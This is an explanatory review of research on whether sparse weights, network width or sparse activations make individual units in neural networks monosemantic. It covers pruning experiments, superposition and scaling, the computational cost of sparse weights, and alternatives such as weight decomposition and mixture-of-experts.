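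Sparse connections should reduce the number of interference weights. Suppose a neuron writes to five of 2,048 residual channels and a later neuron reads from five. If the channels are chosen at random, the two neurons have about a 1.2% chance of sharing one. If they share none, the virtual weight between them through the residual stream is exactly zero. In a dense network, nearly every such pair has a nonzero virtual weight.

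But a shared channel connects every unit that writes to it with every unit that reads from it. If four neurons write unrelated features to one channel, and four later neurons each need a different one of those features, the channel creates 16 virtual weights, 12 of which are interference. With context-dependent reuse, those 12 might never affect the output, because the context keeps the wrong neurons inactive. A low effectiveness score would then show only that the interference does no damage, since the features still share a channel.

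Gao and colleagues did not measure interference weights in their sparse transformers. They only suggested that such models might help researchers study interference weights in dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed single weights from sparse transformers and measured the damage, but removing a weight that writes to a channel affects every unit that reads from that channel. To measure interference, researchers would have to remove the link between one writing unit and one reading unit while leaving the channel's other links intact. Sparse transformers should make this easier, because far fewer pairs of units have a link to test.

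## Are sparse weights the cause, or width and sparse activations?

Sparse weights may not be the only reason neurons are easier to interpret in the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, which also have many units and a limit on how many can be active at once. Korznikov and colleagues show that these two properties can make neurons much easier to interpret even when the weights are dense. Pruning experiments, which remove weights but keep the number of units fixed, have not found individual units easier to interpret, though they removed far fewer connections than Gao and colleagues did.

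Sparse weights, greater width and sparse activations tend to occur together because a network with few connections per unit needs more units to perform as well as a dense one. Drori's sparse story models, for example, had 8 to 32 times as many residual channels as the dense one. Extra width could on its own reduce how much features share units, since it makes units less scarce.

### Changing one setting at a time

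Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights, the total number of parameters and the limit on activations one at a time. They judged each model by its pretraining loss and the size of its circuits.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights | Smaller circuits but a higher loss |
| More total parameters | A better trade-off between loss and circuit size |
| Fewer active units | A better trade-off at first, then a worse one |

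The second row seems to favour width, but with the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model also has fewer connections per unit.

The first row is the cleaner test of weight density, because the number of units and the activation limit stay the same. But the loss rises as the weights become sparser, so the models are not equally capable.

Gao and colleagues also conclude that sparse weights allow more units to be active before features start to share units. This is plausible, since having few connections already discourages spreading features over many active units. But the evidence is indirect, because they measured circuit size rather than the number of meanings per unit.

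Models with the same limit on activations can also differ in how active they are. The rise in kurtosis described earlier suggests that sparse weights concentrate activations by themselves, so they may affect features partly by making activations sparser.

Networks can have sparse activations without a limit on the number of active neurons. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, found that ordinary training pushes weights in a negative direction early on. Combined with ReLU, this left nearly 90% of activations at zero in a small GPT model. A limit that allows a quarter of the neurons to be active would hardly affect such a network. Gao and colleagues use GELU and also limit attention and residual channels, so their limit may matter more.

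### Sparse activations with dense weights

Korznikov and colleagues ran almost the reverse of the weight-sparse experiment. Their main model is a five-layer transformer trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the largest activations stay on for any token. The weights are dense, so every neuron reads from and writes to all 256 residual channels.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each neuron based on the text that activated it most. It then used only this description to sort 20 new examples into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The table gives the average sorting accuracy for 100 randomly chosen neurons, where guessing would score 0.5.

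| MLP | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activation limit, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| No activation limit, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| No activation limit, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Widening the model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised the score by 0.06, and the confidence intervals overlap. Adding the activation limit raised it by another 0.20. In this setting, limiting activations helped much more than widening alone. Weight sparsity cannot explain any of the improvement, because all four models have dense weights.

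The baselines probably have fairly sparse activations too, because they use ReLU. If 90% of the neurons in the widest baseline were off, about 800 would be active, a hundred times as many as in the sparse model. The experiment therefore compares a strict activation limit with whatever sparsity arises naturally. Gao and colleagues' models also have a much looser limit, one unit in four instead of one in 1,024, so the size of its effect may differ.

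The score does not directly count a neuron's meanings, so a neuron that responds to both loud noises and planning verbs could get a high score if its description mentioned both. Rarely active neurons may also be easier to score. In the sparse model, a neuron is active on about 0.1% of tokens on average, so most text that doesn't activate it will be obviously unrelated to its description.

Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by inspecting 20 random neurons at several levels of activation. They found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. But they trained every model from the same random seed, and children's stories contain a limited range of concepts.

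These results seem to conflict with those of Bricken and colleagues, who found that neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. Width may explain the difference, because their calculation had one neuron for four features, too few for each feature to have its own. Sparse activations may therefore separate features only if the network has enough neurons.

Even if every MLP neuron in the sparse model has one meaning, superposition remains in the residual stream. About 8,000 neurons per layer write to only 256 channels, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles. Weight sparsity, by contrast, also discourages features from spreading across residual channels.

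### Squeezing the neurons into a smaller layer

Korznikov and colleagues next tested whether neurons would become polysemantic again if there were too few of them. They trained a "student" MLP with 1,024 neurons and no activation limit to imitate one of the sparse model's MLPs, which has 8,192 neurons. The student was a good but imperfect copy, with a normalized mean squared error of 0.078.

To find which student neurons corresponded to each original neuron, the researchers averaged each student neuron's activation over the inputs that activated the original neuron. They converted these averages into shares that add up to 1, then repeated the calculation from each student neuron to the original neurons.

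For a typical original neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Each student neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original neurons, and one responded to four unrelated kinds of context, including body parts and expressions of time.

The figure of 150 reflects both the smaller number of student neurons and the number of them that each original neuron uses. There are eight original neurons for every student neuron, so a student neuron would carry eight on average if each original used only one student neuron. Each original uses about 20, so there are about 160 connections per student neuron. This is the earlier counting rule, with n/m = 8, d = 20 and r = 160.

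The method may also overstate how many features a student neuron represents. Suppose a student neuron responds to only one original neuron. Seven other originals are active at the same time, and if all eight are equally strong, the right one receives only an eighth of the total and the other seven receive the rest. The method could therefore link even a monosemantic student neuron to many originals.

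Korznikov and colleagues also find that original neurons which are often active together map to similar sets of student neurons, and they interpret this as features being absorbed into the same dense neurons. The same problem affects this finding, because two original neurons that are always active together would have identical averages even if the student represented them on separate neurons.

The student's weights provide more direct evidence of sharing. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the original neurons, giving more influence to those that contributed more to it. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the original neurons.

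This supports the view that a shortage of neurons leads to sharing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of width. The student has fewer neurons, no activation limit and only an eighth as many weights. Training students of several widths, with and without the limit, would separate the effect of width from that of the activation limit. Both networks have dense weights, so the test cannot show whether sparse weights would have prevented the sharing.

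### Pruning trained image networks

Pruning can change weight density without changing width. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. They expected this to give the network more freedom to learn new representations than ordinary fine-tuning would.

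They then compared the image areas where each unit was strongly active with the areas people had labelled as particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. They counted a unit as interpretable if, for at least one concept, the overlap between the two areas was more than 5% of the area covered by either.

Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units and found that the number of interpretable ones stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. The number then gradually declined, starting at about the point where accuracy began to fall. All three networks, trained from different starting points, showed this pattern. Frankle and Bau concluded that pruning did not improve interpretability, and did not harm it before that point.

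More than half of the originally interpretable units also kept their concept after the researchers removed 89% of the weights. Nearly 80% were still interpretable, and about 70% of those recognized the same concept as before.

This comparison comes closest to isolating weight density, since the number of units stayed fixed and accuracy hardly changed over most of the range. But the overlap test is a poor measure of polysemanticity. If a unit is strongly active over 100 pixels and a concept covers 100 pixels, an overlap of ten pixels is enough to pass, because 10/190 is about 5.3%. The unit's other 90 active pixels could show something unrelated. So a unit might gain or lose a second meaning and still pass both before and after pruning.

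The networks also kept far more connections than those of Gao and colleagues. A unit with 2,048 possible inputs keeps about 344 at a density of 16.8%, but only about two at a density of 0.1%. Hundreds of connections still leave room for extensive sharing under the counting argument, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit that appears only when connections are much scarcer.

A later experiment on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) also found no clear effect. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) removed individual weights, input connections or whole channels, and usually retrained the network afterwards. They scored a unit's interpretability by how similar the images that strongly activate it are to each other. The correlation between this score and the amount of pruning was only 0.092.

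The score may be unreliable. Some networks with only 0.1% accuracy scored highly, and output units scored poorly even though each is supposed to recognize a single class. Von Rad and Seuffert suggest that a network which mainly distinguishes colours could have predictable units and still misclassify almost everything. The weak correlation is therefore only limited evidence against a benefit from pruning.

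### Pruning language models

Most recent studies of pruned language models use sparse autoencoders, which can show whether a representation has changed but not whether individual neurons have become monosemantic.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026) removed up to 60% of the weights from three models with one to two billion parameters, without retraining them. They trained separate autoencoders before and after pruning and matched features whose directions were similar. Rare features survived much better than common ones. When the smallest 30% of weights were removed from Google's Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, compared with only 15% of the most common fifth.

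They suggest that pruning disrupts common features more because those features rely on weights that many features share. How the autoencoders were trained could also contribute. Fewer than 4% of features matched between autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds, so the starting point strongly affects which features an autoencoder learns. If the autoencoders for the original and pruned models started from the same seed, rare features might match partly because they receive fewer updates and stay closer to their starting directions.

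Another result shows why reconstruction error is a poor measure of how well features are separated. After 60% of Gemma 3's weights were removed, the share of variation in its activations that an autoencoder failed to explain fell from 37% to 24%. But the pruned model no longer worked. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, had risen from 64 to more than 110,000.

There is a simple reason not to expect ordinary pruning to separate features. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested whether autoencoders trained on dense models still work after pruning removes 25 to 50% of the weights. They show that the damage depends on how much pruning changes a layer's output:

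ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖²

Here, x is the layer's input and ΔW is the change in its weights. Methods that account for the inputs keep this quantity smaller than removing the smallest weights does, and they preserve the autoencoders better. But a method that leaves activations almost unchanged also leaves polysemantic neurons almost unchanged. Training with sparse weights from the start gives a network more opportunity to arrange its features differently.

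### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of weight sparsity on the number of meanings per unit.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays equal or nearly equal | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, varying L0 | Weight density, loss | Width, activation limit | Circuit size |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal width | Activation limit, loss | Width, dense weights | Descriptions of neurons |
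| Frankle and Bau, down to 16.8% density | Weight density | Width, accuracy | Overlap with labelled concepts |
| Sheng and Fu | Weight density, accuracy | Width | Circuits and their overlap |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored individual weights, rather than neurons, in Drori's sparse and dense story models. They describe the models as having the same architecture, but the dense model in Drori's post was much narrower than the sparse ones. If those are the models they tested, width could account for part of the difference they found.

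Sheng and Fu show that it is practical to vary weight sparsity at a fixed width. They trained the same eight-layer transformer, with 2,048 residual channels, with dense weights and with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its weights at zero, using three random seeds for each. Even at 90%, a neuron that reads from those channels keeps about 205 connections on average. A decisive experiment would need to extend this range to models in which about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

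In that experiment, researchers would train models of equal width, with the same limit on activations, and vary only the fraction of nonzero weights. Sparser models would usually have a higher loss, so researchers would also need to compare models at the same loss, for example by using earlier checkpoints of the denser ones. They would then sample units at random and check what activates each one across the full range of text, looking at weak as well as strong activations, both positive and negative.

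Comparing sparse and dense models with the same activation limit would measure the overall effect of sparse weights, including any effect from making activations sparser. To find out whether sparse weights also help in some other way, researchers would have to match how often units are active in the two models. If the difference between the models then disappeared, sparse weights would probably work mainly by making activations sparser.

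Korznikov and colleagues have released 35 transformers that could serve as the dense half of this experiment. The models cover seven widths and five activation settings, with checkpoints from every 10% of training. Comparing them with weight-sparse versions would show whether limiting connections improves neurons that already have sparse activations.

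## What does it cost to give each feature its own unit?

A network that gives every feature its own unit must either leave features out or have more units. In toy models, adding units can remove most of the sharing of units between features without raising the loss. Training a language model with very sparse weights takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of similar ability. Other methods take less computation, but each leaves some features sharing units.

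### Dropping features or adding units

When features are rare, having them share dimensions is often the best use of limited space, as the allocation rule of Scherlis and colleagues shows. In those cases, forbidding sharing raises the loss unless the network gets more units. Suppose a layer has 100 units for 1,000 features, and a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If every unit serves one feature, the layer can represent only the 100 most common features and misses 31% of all feature occurrences. With 500 units it still misses 9%, and it needs 1,000 to miss none.

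Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested what extra units can achieve. They generated 512 features, each present 1/64 of the time, and used a fixed random matrix to compress them into 64 numbers. A network with one hidden layer had to recover the features from those numbers. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

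With 1,024 hidden neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had almost monosemantic neurons. So this task has several equally good solutions, and the training procedure affects which one the network finds.

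Because the features share 64 input numbers, each feature slightly excites the neurons that detect other features. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which help remove this interference. If interference alone gives a neuron an input of 0.2 and its own feature alone gives it 0.9, a bias of −0.3 makes the output zero in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started all biases near −1, so that no neuron was active, and used a small weight decay to move the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network minimized the original loss. The effect on the loss depended on the number of hidden neurons.

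| Hidden neurons | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with biases starting near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Monosemantic neurons therefore did not reduce accuracy once there were more neurons than features, but they required more weights. Each hidden neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing connections, so 1,024 neurons need about 590,000 weights. That is twice as many as 512 neurons need, although the loss hardly improves beyond 512 neurons.

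Some sharing also remained. In the most monosemantic networks, about 65 neurons responded to most of the features, and together they raised each output slightly in proportion to the feature's strength. The number of these neurons roughly matched the length of the input list, with 33 for a list of 32 numbers and 130 for a list of 128. The input list still held 512 features in 64 dimensions. The method also depends on features being rare. When about 128 features were present at once, twice the length of the 64-number list, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

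### What superposition contributes as networks widen

The toy task had a known and fairly small number of features. Language models may have far too many features to give each its own unit in practice. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important reason why wider models have a lower loss.

One study used weight decay to control superposition in a version of Elhage and colleagues' storage model. Strong decay shrinks the directions of less common features to zero, leaving roughly one feature per dimension. Reversing the decay pushes every feature's direction towards length 1, so the network represents all the features, but their directions overlap.

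With little superposition, the loss comes mainly from the features that the network leaves out. If the frequency of a feature falls as 1/rank^α, with α above 1, the loss of a network with m dimensions falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlap between directions. For n directions of length 1, the largest squared overlap is at least

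(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. For 1,000 features, it is about 0.009 in 100 dimensions and 0.004 in 200. Liu and colleagues found that the loss also falls roughly as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies. With α = 1.2, doubling the width should therefore lower the loss by about 13% without superposition and by about half with it.

They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the toy model's prediction.

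The match is suggestive, but wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the loss from the transformer layers, and tokens are only a stand-in for features. Still, if the argument is right, forbidding superposition gives up an efficient way to lower the loss. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

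Their measure also shows that Gao and colleagues work in a favourable setting. Most of Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers have as many residual channels as their vocabulary has tokens (2,048), so each token could in principle have its own channel. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 24 times as many channels, and more abstract features would need additional ones.

### The capability–interpretability frontier

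Gao and colleagues plotted each model's pretraining loss against the average size of its circuits to measure how much sparse weights hurt performance. The best models, those that no other model beats on both loss and circuit size, form a frontier. Removing weights moves a model along this frontier, making its circuits smaller but its predictions less accurate.

A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both measures, as described earlier. It can do everything the smaller one can by leaving the extra entries at zero, and its connections can go in more places. The position of each weight carries about 5 bits of information when one million nonzero weights are spread among ten million entries, and about 11 bits when they are spread among a billion.

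This suggests that adding more zero weights could offset the capability lost in making a model interpretable. But the frontier uses circuit size to measure interpretability, so it does not show how much capability is lost for each monosemantic unit. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review of the field, still describes this as a challenge and adds that training is expensive. Gao and colleagues eventually hope for a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, but they think it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way.

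### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Training and using a sparse model takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training and using a dense model of similar ability. Much of the waste comes from multiplying by zero. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, an ordinary matrix multiplication performs 1,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result.

Skipping the zeros is difficult on current chips. A graphics processor gets most of its speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. A block that size has 32,768 entries, so at a density of 1 in 1,000 it contains about 33 nonzero weights on average. If these are scattered at random, almost no block is empty, so the chip has to load and multiply nearly every block.

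The processor also has general-purpose circuits that can pick out individual weights, but they are much slower. Gao and colleagues report that on Nvidia's H100, the block circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the general-purpose circuits about 60 trillion. If finding and moving the weights took no time, skipping zeros would be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster below about 1%.

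At 1 in 1,000, the same idealized calculation gives a 60-fold saving, but their training method cannot yet use it:

- Computing updates for the absent connections as well as the present ones means multiplying two dense matrices.
- AdamW keeps running averages for every weight. Discarding most of them saved memory but made training noticeably worse.
- Because connections disappear gradually, much of the run takes place before the network reaches its final sparsity.

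Chips can handle some regular patterns of zeros more efficiently. One supported pattern requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but it at most doubles the speed. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights would remain less efficient, because the wiring needed to send any weight to any position takes up space that could hold more arithmetic circuits. But they expect better software and training methods to reduce the present inefficiency considerably.

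### Better per weight, worse per calculation

These drawbacks seem to conflict with the experiments of Kong and colleagues, in which wide, sparse networks were more accurate than dense ones. The results differ because the researchers held different quantities constant when comparing networks.

| What the networks have in common | Which kind does better | Who found this |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | Wide and sparse | Kong and colleagues; Gao and colleagues |
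| Total number of entries | Dense | Gao and colleagues |
| Amount of computation | Dense | Jermyn and colleagues; Gao and colleagues |

Suppose a sparse network has one million nonzero weights among a billion entries and performs as well as a dense network with five million weights. The sparse network uses one-fifth as many nonzero weights. But if the chip also multiplies by the zeros, the sparse network needs 200 times as many multiplications as the dense one.

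Jermyn and colleagues hoped that sparse weights would reduce the computation their wider layers needed. They chose the connections at random before training and never changed them. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers achieved a lower loss with the same computation. Gao and colleagues instead select the connections during training, which should make better use of each weight but takes extra computation to consider all the absent ones.

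### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

One workaround is to keep using the dense model and train a sparse model to explain it. Gao and colleagues did this with bridges placed before every attention block and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back.

Accurate translation alone would not ensure that the models compute in the same way. The researchers therefore also trained the sparse model so that hybrids, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest, reproduced the dense model's predictions. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP blocks, so dense and sparse blocks can be combined in 256 ways. To save computation, the researchers trained only on hybrids that switch between models once.

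The researchers also changed the channel for lines that need a colon. This made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the quote-type test described earlier. Because the researchers picked both channels by hand in small models, these tests show that bridges can work but not how much of a dense model bridges can explain.

Bridges also leave the dense model's units as polysemantic as before, and they still require training a sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the training required by using only text related to a particular concern, such as deception or refusal.

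### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Sparse weight decomposition starts from a dense model's weights and avoids training a sparse model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

A new set of units sits between A and B. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. This can expose simple structure in a dense matrix. For example, a 100 by 100 matrix of ones has 10,000 nonzero weights. A single intermediate unit can do the same computation with 200 by adding all the inputs and copying the sum to every output.

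The method finds the two matrices by alternately adjusting one while holding the other fixed. The adjustments aim to keep the layer's outputs close to the originals on sample text, which allows larger errors for activation patterns that rarely occur.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the transformer layers of GPT-2 Small this way. The replacement had 26.77 million nonzero weights, and small errors accumulated across layers, giving a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values while keeping their positions fixed lowered the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45.

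The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, less than 1% of the 2.884 billion used to train the sparse model. This comparison leaves out the original training of GPT-2. The models were much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, with about 68% of the weights removed instead of up to 99.9%.

Circuits in the decomposed model were about as small as those in the sparse-trained model on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the sparse-trained model's circuits did little or no harm, while deleting the decomposed model's circuits reduced performance. But Yan and colleagues trained the sparse model without a limit on activations, so this is not a direct comparison with Gao and colleagues' models.

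The new units sit inside the connections between GPT-2's neurons and residual channels and do not replace either. A polysemantic neuron therefore stays polysemantic and can pass several features to a new unit through one weight. In one small check, Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit that compares numbers, and four seemed to represent numbers, quantities or measurements. They caution against assuming that every unit is monosemantic or works independently.

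### Sparsity through experts

Mixture-of-experts models save computation in a way that suits current chips. They divide an MLP into parts called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The weights inside an expert are dense, so the chip can multiply them in large blocks and skip the experts the router didn't select.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that mixture-of-experts models are more monosemantic when they use a smaller share of their experts at a time. They suggest that such models might be more interpretable without performing worse.

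*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests how well concepts can be detected in language models from the activations of one or more neurons. In dense models, a single neuron often did poorly and adding neurons helped. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly as good as many, and the advantage over dense models was largest when the detector could use only one neuron.

This is evidence that concepts are less spread out, but a good detector for one concept may also respond to concepts missing from the test examples. Experts could also help partly by separating contexts. If code and prose go to different experts, the network does not need to use the same neuron for brackets in code and question words in prose. But all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, where features can still share channels.

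Gao and colleagues propose combining experts with sparse weights. They suspect that a network could then have more nonzero weights before its computations start to share them, because it would not use every weight on every token.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, borrowed the idea of experts to make sparse activations more efficient. Before each MLP, their model represents the residual stream as a few active features from a much larger fixed list, and the MLP receives only those features. The model searches the list in stages, much as a router selects experts, and calculates each feature's direction from its number in the list instead of storing the direction.

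They trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and estimate that this takes 8 to 14 times the resources needed to train a dense model of similar ability. They give that range for the larger size, but their measurements imply about 8 times for the larger size and 14 times for the smaller one. The larger model needed 6.7 times as many tokens as its dense counterpart, and each token took 1.22 times as long to process.

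The method gives features separate entries in the list, but its weights are dense and the features' directions still overlap in the residual stream. Changing a few features altered the model's answers more reliably than doing the same with sparse autoencoders trained on dense models, but the features scored lower on an automated test of how well short descriptions fit them. Mack and colleagues found that an entry's positive and negative activations usually represented unrelated concepts, so they counted each entry as two features.
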